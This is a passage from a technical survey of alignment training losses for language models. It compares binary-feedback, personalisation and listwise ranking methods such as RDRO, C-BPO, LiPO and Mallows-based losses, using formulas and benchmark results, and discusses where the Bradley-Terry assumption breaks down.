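DDRO had the best TruthfulQA score with all four models, though its lead over BCO was at most about two points. On AlpacaEval, the only benchmark that judges open-ended responses, KTO beat DDRO by 13 to 16 points with every model, a gap the paper calls slight. The other benchmarks can't separate the methods well because models this weak score near the bottom of the scale. The Pythia models solved 2% to 3% of the GSM8K problems, and on MMLU they scored near the 25% expected from guessing.

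In a second experiment, Higuchi and Suzuki split UltraFeedback pairs into binary labels for DDRO and gave DPO the intact pairs. DDRO's AlpacaEval win rate was 4 to 8 points higher than DPO's with all four models, and scores on the other benchmarks were close. This is a good result for a method that never uses the pairing. The second experiment didn't include KTO. In the first, KTO's learning rate was ten times DDRO's, which may explain some of the AlpacaEval gap between them.

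### A bounded ratio

In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) trace DDRO's gradient spikes to the ratio p⁻/p⁺. If people never approve of a certain kind of response, p⁺ is zero for those responses and the ratio is infinite. They also point out that the added log σ changes the loss, so the consistency proof no longer covers what DDRO minimises in practice.

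Their method, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), estimates p⁺/π_ref instead. This ratio can't exceed 1/t, because the good responses make up a share t of the reference policy's output. It is also simpler to model, since the policy's estimate of it is just R. The loss trains a classifier to tell good responses from the reference policy's responses in general. It needs no extra samples from the reference policy, because the mixture assumption lets the good and bad examples stand in for them. With T for the log-ratio, the losses are

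$$\ell_{\text{good}} = (1+t)\log(1+e^{T}) - T, \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = (1-t)\log(1+e^{T})$$

The table shows the gradient weights for t = 0.5.

| Log-ratio | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.97, up | 0.01, down |
| 0 | 0.25, up | 0.25, down |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.33, down |
| 4 | 0.47, down | 0.49, down |

No weight exceeds 1, so a single example can't dominate the batch as it could in DDRO. Training raises the probability of a good response until it is 1/t times what it was before (twice, here), and lowers it if it rises past that limit. This limit replaces the KL penalty. RDRO also differs from KTO in giving nearly full weight to a good response that has become much less likely.

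Takahashi and colleagues prove that RDRO is consistent and that its error bound is much tighter than DDRO's. Both bounds shrink with the square root of the number of labels, but DDRO's also contains 1/m², where m is the probability of the rarest response in p⁺. For text, m is so small that DDRO's bound is useless at any realistic amount of data. RDRO's bound has 1/t instead of 1/m².

Even the improved bound barely constrains the policy when responses are long. It limits the average squared difference between the probabilities that the policy and p⁺ give to a response. Any particular 100-word answer usually has a tiny probability under p⁺, so this average is close to zero even for a policy that behaves quite differently from p⁺.

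The experiments used instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and two datasets. One was the GPT-3.5 data from the DDRO tests, in which each prompt has either a good or a bad response. The other was kto-mix-14k, made by splitting about 7,000 pairs. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs.

| Data and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
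|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 data, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 data, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-3.5 data, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Split pairs, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Intact pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO did slightly better than DDRO on the GPT-3.5 data and no better on the split pairs. Its lead over KTO was clearer, particularly with Llama 8B. DPO did better than RDRO with both Qwen models but worse with both Llama models.

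KTO's results changed the most from the 2025 paper, where it had led on AlpacaEval by a wide margin. Its learning rate was ten times lower this time, at the bottom of the range Hugging Face recommends, and the models and the judge were also different. But undertraining can't be the whole explanation. Llama 8B trained with KTO scored 67% on BBH with the split pairs but 19% with the GPT-3.5 data, compared with 62% for DDRO and 70% for RDRO on the GPT-3.5 data. Jung and colleagues had also seen KTO do badly when the good and bad labels came from different prompts, as they do in the GPT-3.5 data. However, RDRO doesn't correct for this mismatch either, so something else may have gone wrong in the KTO runs.

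The assumptions behind the consistency proofs don't hold in these tests. The proofs assume that the reference policy wrote the responses, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote those in the first dataset. They also assume that every prompt has the same approval rate, but Jung and colleagues found that the rate in this data varies sharply between chat and question-answering tasks. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest estimating a separate rate for each prompt. RDRO worked reasonably well even without the theoretical guarantee, and on the GPT-3.5 data it beat DDRO at every value of t they tried.

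### Personalising a model from binary feedback

Methods for binary feedback can also adapt a model to one person. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, do this without collecting ratings. They treat texts the person has written, such as reviews or headlines, as good examples and texts by other people as bad ones. DPO doesn't fit this data because different people rarely write in response to the same prompt.

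However, other people's texts are not really bad. A competent review by a stranger shares most of its qualities with one by the target user, so penalising it makes the model less likely to write a good review as well as less likely to write in the stranger's style.

Ma and colleagues deal with this using positive-unlabeled learning, a set of techniques for training a classifier when one class has labels and the rest of the data is a mixture. They assume that a share α of the other people's writing looks like the target user's and that only the rest is truly different. The average loss from treating all of it as bad is then a weighted average of the two parts. They can estimate the first part from the user's own texts and subtract it:

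$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[\ell_{\text{good}}\big] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}\big[\ell_{\text{bad}}\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[\ell_{\text{bad}}\big]\Big)$$

Here ℓ_good and ℓ_bad are BCO's losses for a good and a bad example. The maximum stops the corrected term from going negative, which would let the model overfit. The method, called C-BPO, estimates α before training from the similarity between users' histories. It also keeps separate running averages of the implicit reward for the user and for everyone else, so that the larger group doesn't skew the shift δ.

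They trained Mistral-7B on five writing tasks and measured ROUGE-1, the overlap between the model's words and what the user actually wrote.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
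| DPO with generated bad examples (CoPE) | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

Without the correction, KTO and BCO did worse on every task than fine-tuning on the user's own texts, so adding other people's writing made the results worse. With the correction, the same kind of data gave the best results, though the lead over CoPE was only 0.006 to 0.020. ROUGE is a crude measure of style because it counts shared words and would miss a change in tone.

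The correction mattered most when the other users resembled the target user. KTO and BCO lost the most accuracy in that case, and C-BPO needed a larger α. More data from other people didn't always help. When Ma and colleagues used less than half of the user's history, adding 1.5 times as much text from others gave worse results than adding an equal amount. The method needs many people's raw writing in one place, which rules it out for systems that keep each user's data on their own device.

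## Learning from rankings of several responses

Binary labels take little effort to collect because an annotator judges one response at a time. Rankings save effort because the annotator reads the prompt once and then makes several judgements about it. *LiPO* gives this as the reason human preference data often comes as ranked lists. Ordering four responses takes one reading of the prompt and one of each response. Collecting the six pairwise comparisons it contains as separate tasks takes six readings of the prompt and twelve of responses. Generating several responses per prompt also saves computation, because the model can process the prompt once and sample them all from it.

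Many training pipelines then reduce the list to pairs. Tang and Feng (*Beyond Pairwise*, 2025) note that OpenAI split each human ranking into pairs when it trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Many academic studies have a reward model score several responses and keep only the best and the worst. Listwise methods instead use the whole ranking in a single loss.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If y₁ comes first and y_K last, the probability of the ranking is

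$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses there is only one choice to make, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose three summaries of the beach post, A, C and B, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and then prefers C to B with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The ranking A, C, B therefore has a probability of 0.49. The exact reverse has a probability of 0.02, and the other four orders account for the rest.

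### Listwise DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived a listwise version of DPO in an appendix but ran no experiments with it. The derivation replaces each reward with the implicit reward r̂ plus β log Z(x). Every exponential then contains the same factor, Z(x) to the power β, because all the responses answer the same prompt. At stage k,

$$\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}\,Z(x)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j\ge k} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}\,Z(x)^{\beta}} = \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j\ge k} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

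The partition function cancels at every stage, just as it does for a pair. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

The listwise loss weights responses differently from DPO run on every pair in the list. For a list of eight responses at the start of training, when all the implicit rewards are zero, DPO on all 28 pairs pushes the best response up as hard as it pushes the worst one down. The listwise loss pushes the worst response down about twice as hard as it pushes the best one up (1.72 against 0.88, leaving out the factor β), because the worst response loses at all seven stages, while the best one takes part only in the first.

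### RRHF and PRO

Two methods from 2023 learn from lists without a reference policy. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, score each response by p, its average log-probability per token. They add up a hinge loss over all pairs in the list and fine-tune on the best response at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

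RRHF's hinge has no margin, unlike SLiC-HF's, so a pair stops contributing to the loss as soon as its order is right. Averaging per token also removes much of SLiC-HF's sensitivity to length. In the earlier example with a long preferred summary and a short rejected one, the averages are −1.50 and −1.67, so the pair is already in the right order under RRHF.

Yuan and colleagues used RRHF to train Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, on Anthropic-HH. For each prompt, a reward model ranked six responses, four sampled from the starting model and two from the dataset. Human raters saw little difference between RRHF and PPO. RRHF won 27% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. Its average reward was between −1.03 and −0.96, depending on the sampling method. Drawing four responses from the original Alpaca and keeping the best one scored −0.97. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF teaches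 a model to produce in one attempt a response like the one it would get by choosing the best of several. The quality of the sampled responses therefore limits how good the trained model can get.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts the same per-token average into the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Its method, PRO, also fine-tunes on the top response. When reward-model scores are available, PRO can use them to set a temperature for each comparison, so that a much worse response gets a stronger penalty than a slightly worse one.

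LLaMA-7B was trained on the pairs in Anthropic-HH, then on lists of three made by adding a response from Alpaca or ChatGPT to each pair. One reward model ranked the responses in each list, and a different one produced the scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| With a response from Alpaca | 59.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
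| With a response from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 63.1 | 68.0 |

Adding an extra response mattered more than the choice of loss. A response from ChatGPT raised every method's score by more than 10 points, while PRO's lead over DPO ranged from slightly negative to about 4 points. PRO also led by 2.6 points on plain pairs, where there are no rankings of more than two responses to learn from, so that part of its advantage must come from something else, such as the per-token average or the fine-tuning term. When the lists included ChatGPT's responses, the fine-tuning term may also have helped by teaching the model to imitate ChatGPT, which scored 68.5.

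### LiPO: alignment as learning to rank

Search engines have a similar problem, since they must put the best documents for a query first. *LiPO* applies methods from that field, called learning to rank, to preference tuning. It treats the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents, and the implicit reward as the relevance score. Seen this way, several preference losses are the same as older ranking losses. DPO on all pairs is the logistic loss of RankNet (2005), and listwise DPO and PRO use a loss called ListMLE (2008).

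The existing methods share the weakness of using only the order of the responses. Suppose each response has a quality label between 0 and 1. These methods treat a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Putting the worst response on top is a serious mistake in the first list, but the responses in the second are nearly tied, and their order could easily be noise.

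The proposed method, LiPO-λ, keeps DPO's logistic loss on each pair but multiplies it by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LiPO-}\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)}\big)\right]$$

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here ψ is a response's quality label, and τ is its position in the list sorted by the policy's current implicit rewards. The first factor grows with the difference in quality, and the second is large when one of the responses is near the top. Their product is how much swapping the two responses would change discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search results in which good documents count most in the first few places.

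In both sets of labels, A is the best summary, C is second and B is the worst. Suppose the policy ranks them in reverse, with B first and A third. The table shows how heavily each mistake is weighted under each set of labels.

| Pair | Current positions | Weight, labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Weight, labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 and 1 | 0.706 | 0.014 |
| C and B | 2 and 1 | 0.217 | 0.005 |
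| A and C | 3 and 2 | 0.108 | 0.002 |

In the first list, ranking the worst summary above the best is penalized more than six times as heavily as ranking A and C in the wrong order. The labels of A and C differ by 0.49, as do those of C and B, but the A–C pair gets half the weight because neither response is at the top. In the second list, all the weights are about fifty times smaller, so near-ties hardly affect training. The positions change as the policy learns, so the weight of a given pair can vary widely during training.

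### The LiPO experiments

The main experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summaries and the helpful half of Anthropic-HH. The fine-tuned model wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter T5 judge compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. All the losses used the same lists, and the pairwise losses used every pair in each list. The table gives win rates against the target texts, first from the T5 judge that labelled the lists and then from PaLM 2-L.

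| Loss | Reddit, labelling judge | Reddit, PaLM 2 | HH, labelling judge | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise sigmoid | 64.14% | 49.28% | 71.35% | 25.72% |
| Normalised hinge | 87.23% | 67.16% | 89.68% | 42.07% |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

The labelling judge was also used to select a checkpoint from each run, so its win rates partly measure how well a policy learned that judge's preferences. LiPO-λ also came first with PaLM 2 as the judge, leading by about one point on Reddit, with overlapping confidence intervals, and by a more convincing three points on Anthropic-HH. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on Reddit and 1.0 on Anthropic-HH.

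The pointwise loss did far worse than any loss that compares responses. It is the plain classifier from the previous section, with fractional labels instead of "good" and "bad" labels. It has neither BCO's shift nor KTO's reference point, so this result does not show how well those methods would do on the same lists.

Human raters favoured LiPO-λ more clearly than PaLM 2 did. They compared three Reddit summaries side by side and chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, and the rest were ties. On Anthropic-HH, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. The methods' ratings on a five-point scale were much closer. On Reddit, LiPO-λ averaged 3.80 and DPO 3.63.

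A model had ranked all of these lists, and the only test on human rankings used OpenAssistant. The researchers kept English prompts with exactly three ranked replies, which left about 2,600 for training and 155 for validation. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ won 27.10% of comparisons with the target texts, DPO 25.48% and Plackett-Luce 23.54%. LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two and a half of the 155 prompts, which is too small to mean much.

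The human rankings also removed one of LiPO-λ's two sources of information, the size of the quality differences between responses. Without scores, every list of three gets the same labels, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so the method treats near-ties and large differences alike. It can still give more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. Getting real quality labels requires a judge to make many comparisons, and their number grows with the square of the list's length.

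### Choosing the best few

People may find it easy to pick a favourite from five responses but hard to say which of two mediocre ones should come fourth. In Tang and Feng's framework, ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO; ICLR 2026), the judge either picks the best response in a set or ranks the top k. The loss can come from any model of how people choose, provided that the model's probabilities depend only on the rewards and are easy to compute.

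One such model is the multinomial logit, which amounts to the first k stages of Plackett-Luce. The first stage alone suits data with one good response and several bad ones. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to instructions with many constraints. It compares a response that meets all of them with several that ignore or reverse requirements such as an encouraging tone, and nobody has to rank the failures.

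RCPO's other main example is a Mallows model. It assumes that there is one true ranking and that people's rankings scatter around it, becoming exponentially less likely the further they are from it. A parameter φ between 0 and 1 controls how widely they scatter. In the version that Tang and Feng use, the chance of picking a response from a set S is

$$P(y\mid S) = \frac{\phi^{\,d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}$$

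where d is the number of responses in the set that are truly better. With φ = 0.5 and five responses, people pick the true best 52% of the time, the second best 26%, and the worst 3%. The size of the quality gaps makes no difference. This is the opposite of LiPO's approach, since the Mallows model deliberately discards the scores that LiPO-λ was designed to use. Tang and Feng suggest that ignoring them makes training more robust to noisy feedback.

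For a single choice y_w, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\phi(x)\sum_{y_i\in S,\;y_i\ne y_w}\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big]$$

The sum is a smoothed count of the responses that the policy places above the chosen one. The factor in front gives more weight to prompts on which people are likely to agree. φ is unknown for a given prompt, so Tang and Feng estimate it from how uncertain the language model is about each next token. Because the smoothing uses σ and not log σ, the loss flattens out when the policy is badly wrong, so, like KTO, it gives little weight to such examples.

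To test these losses, Tang and Feng sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the trained models.

| Loss and feedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst response | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| Mallows, best and worst response | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
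| Logit, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Logit, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

The best new method beat DPO by almost 13 points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate but by less than one point after correcting for length, so much of the gain probably comes from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the lead disappeared when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with DPO scoring 25.9% and the top-two Mallows loss 25.8%. With other base models, the Mallows loss beat DPO by six points on the length-controlled measure for Mistral-7B but lost by more than two for Gemma-2-9B.

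Longer rankings did not steadily improve results. The length-controlled win rate rose from 39.2% for the best of five to 42.0% for the top two, then fell to 41.1% for the top three and 39.9% for the top four. Tang and Feng think the lower places add noise because they are harder to judge.

### Allowing for wrong rankings

A mistake at the top of a ranking does particular damage under Plackett-Luce, because the first choice is made from the whole list. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, guard against such mistakes by supposing that each observed ranking may be wrong with a small probability ρ, and that the true ranking is then whichever one the policy finds most surprising:

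$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst-case ranking is always the reverse of the policy's own order, so one sort finds it without checking all 40,320 possible rankings of eight responses. If the policy's implicit rewards for A, C and B are 2, 1 and 0, the observed ranking A, C, B has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse has a loss of 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the combined loss is 0.87. The reverse ranking's loss grows as the policy spreads the scores further apart, so the correction discourages the policy from becoming too confident in any order.

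They tested this by deliberately corrupting the training rankings in UltraFeedback's lists of four responses. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's rankings agreed with clean held-out rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
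| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The correction gave a clear benefit only in the last row, where every training ranking has the wrong winner. At more plausible noise levels, it gained less than 0.01 over plain Plackett-Luce, and it lost slightly more than that on clean data. It is also sensitive to ρ. With ρ = 0.10, it did worse than plain Plackett-Luce in all four conditions.

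### Ranked f-divergences

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) introduces f-RPO, which sorts the responses in a ranking into two overlapping groups. High-ranked responses count mostly towards an "aligned" group, and low-ranked ones towards an "unaligned" group. Training then increases the f-divergence between the two groups' distributions. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, and they include the KL divergence.

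The version that did best in most of their tests uses total variation, another member of the family. For a list of five with their recommended weights, its loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-0.40\,\sigma(\hat r_1)-0.26\,\sigma(\hat r_2)-0.07\,\sigma(\hat r_3)+0.19\,\sigma(\hat r_4)+0.54\,\sigma(\hat r_5)\big]$$

where r̂₁ is the implicit reward of the top response and r̂₅ that of the bottom one. No term compares one response with another. The ranking only decides whether a response counts as good or bad and how much it counts, so the loss is essentially KTO with a reference point of zero and a weight for each rank. Haldar and colleagues themselves classify KTO as the total-variation case for binary preferences.

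They trained base models, which had no instruction tuning, and used GPT-4.1-mini to compare each model's AlpacaEval answers before and after training.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Mallows | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

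The gains over Plackett-Luce are large with the three smaller models, but the test was narrow. The training set had only 1,675 prompts, and all the methods used the same learning rate and the same β, which may have suited some losses better than others. The rankings were also unusually easy. Five generators of varying strength wrote the responses, and the researchers kept only lists in which every pair of neighbouring responses had clearly different reward-model scores. Real annotators' rankings would contain many more responses of similar quality.

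### A better loss or more comparisons?

The listwise likelihood seems to contribute little. For a fair comparison with Plackett-Luce, Haldar and colleagues trained DPO on all ten pairs from each ranking of five responses, for the same number of steps. They measured the Spearman correlation between the trained model's order and the target order, which is 1 for a perfect match. Switching from DPO to Plackett-Luce raised the correlation from 0.100 to 0.113 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.042 to 0.047 at 1.5 billion, and from 0.448 to 0.453 at 7 billion. In the LiPO experiments, which also used the same lists for both losses, Plackett-Luce had no advantage over DPO.

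More comparisons per prompt sometimes help. *LiPO* reports that on the Reddit data, most losses, including DPO, improved when lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as they grew longer. Tang and Feng, however, found that DPO did worse when they replaced the single best-and-worst pair with all the pairs implied by a top-two ranking. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5.

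The two studies handled the pairs differently, which may explain the conflict. In the LiPO experiments, all the pairs from a list entered the loss together, and the researchers kept the best checkpoint. Tang and Feng's version made the dataset several times larger, so the policy probably took many more training steps and may have drifted too far. The extra pairs are also harder to learn from than the original one, since most of them compare responses of similar quality.

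Online training is another way to separate the effect of longer lists from the effect of the loss. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B generate either two or four responses to each prompt during training, and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| List length | No correction | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 27.7% |
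| 4 | 23.8% | 28.9% |

Doubling the list length lowered the win rate by about one point without the correction and raised it by about one point with the correction. The correction changed the win rate more than the longer list did, even for plain pairs.

The Mallows results also suggest that most of the improvement these studies credit to rankings comes from how a loss weights mistakes, which a method can change without collecting rankings. Switching from DPO's loss to the Mallows loss on the same best-and-worst pairs raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points, and moving from pairs to the top two of five responses added 4.3. On Arena-Hard, the change of loss accounted for 3.9 of the 4.6 points gained. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the pairwise Mallows loss beat the top-two version by 27.4% to 25.8%.

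## Which methods assume the Bradley-Terry model

DPO's need for pairs and its Bradley-Terry assumption come from different parts of its loss. It needs pairs because subtracting one response's implicit reward from the other's removes β log Z(x). It assumes Bradley-Terry because it applies log σ to the difference, which treats the difference as the log-odds that people prefer the first response. Replacing log σ with a hinge or squared loss removes this assumption, but the method still needs pairs.

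Any of these losses can run on data in the right format, even if the method's assumptions are false. But if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's population optimum is no longer guaranteed to maximise the KL-regularised objective for the true reward. The table lists what each method's derivation assumes about people's judgements.

| Method | Needs pairs? | Assumes Bradley-Terry? | What it assumes about judgements |
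|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | The score difference sets the odds of each choice |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | No | The order is right; the odds play no part |
| IPO | Yes | No | Each pair has some preference probability |
| Listwise DPO | Rankings | Yes, as Plackett-Luce | People rank by repeated choice |
| KTO | No | No | People value responses along an S-shaped curve around a reference point |
| BCO | No | Not directly | Approval is a logistic function of the implicit reward |
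| DRO | No | No | The label is a numerical reward |
| DDRO | No | No | No preference model, but the same approval rate on every prompt |

A method that learns from rankings doesn't have to assume Plackett-Luce either, since the Mallows losses also learn from them. Higuchi and Suzuki argue that KTO depends on prospect theory in the way that DPO depends on Bradley-Terry. The parallel is loose, because Ethayarajh and colleagues don't prove that KTO recovers the right policy, even assuming that people judge text as prospect theory describes.

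### Preferences that run in circles

Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption even with only three responses. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score gap in each pair is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so under the model exactly 88% must prefer A to C.

The clearest contradiction is a cycle. Higuchi and Suzuki suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with the same probability t, where t is not one half. If scores could produce these preferences, they would satisfy

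$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\sigma(r_B-r_C)=\sigma(r_C-r_A)=t$$

The logistic function always increases, so the three differences must be equal. They also add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Each difference is therefore zero, which makes t equal to σ(0), or one half. This contradicts the starting assumption, so no scores can produce the cycle.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each reader is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

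IPO and KTO don't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but in this symmetric case they give the same result as DPO. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, each summary wins half of its comparisons. DPO then gives all three the same implicit reward, which leaves the policy equal to the reference policy, and IPO does the same. If KTO trains on the split pairs with equal weights, each summary gets as many good labels as bad ones, and their effects cancel. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares with RLHF and DPO, treats the cycle differently. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Without a KL constraint, that policy would produce the three summaries equally often, regardless of the reference policy.

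Less symmetric violations of Bradley-Terry do change what DPO learns. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's optimum ranks responses by their Borda count, whatever form the preferences take. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives in the data. This ranking matches the order of the true rewards when Bradley-Terry holds, but otherwise it can depend on which alternatives the data contain.

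### IPO and near-certain preferences

Bradley-Terry converts a preference probability p into a score gap of log(p/(1−p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, objected to the effect of this conversion when nearly everyone prefers the same response.

| Share preferring A to B | Gap in implicit reward, DPO | Gap in implicit reward, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
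| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

A rise in agreement from 99% to 99.9% reflects almost no change in what people think of the two responses, but it widens DPO's reward gap by 2.3. At 100%, no finite gap is large enough, so β no longer limits how far the policy moves. Unanimity is common because most pairs in a dataset have only one label, which counts as 100% agreement.

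IPO avoids this by maximising a win rate instead of a score. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has something finite to balance. On a dataset of pairs, this objective leads to IPO's squared loss. If a share p of people prefer A, the average loss is

$$p\,(z-1)^2+(1-p)\,(z+1)^2$$

where z is A's implicit reward minus B's. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = 2p − 1, the figures in the last column. This works for any preference probabilities, including circular ones. But the win rate in question is the Borda count, as Gölz and colleagues point out, so IPO's result also depends on which responses the data contain.

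Some labels look unanimous only because researchers have combined several votes into one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, note that existing methods treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Bradley-Terry can represent a 3-to-2 split as a reward gap of 0.41, but training on only the majority label discards the split. Training on all five votes separately would keep it.

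The paper's own method, RGPO, estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives a pair more weight when reliable annotators agree on it. It assumes that every comparison has a true answer, which the paper describes as a statistical device for combining votes. But an annotator with steady but unusual tastes will often disagree with the inferred answer, so the method will count that person as unreliable.

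### Near-copies in a ranking

Plackett-Luce extends the Bradley-Terry assumption to longer lists. Under this model, the odds of choosing A over B from a list are e^(r_A − r_B), no matter what else the list contains, because both probabilities have the same denominator. Economists and psychologists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

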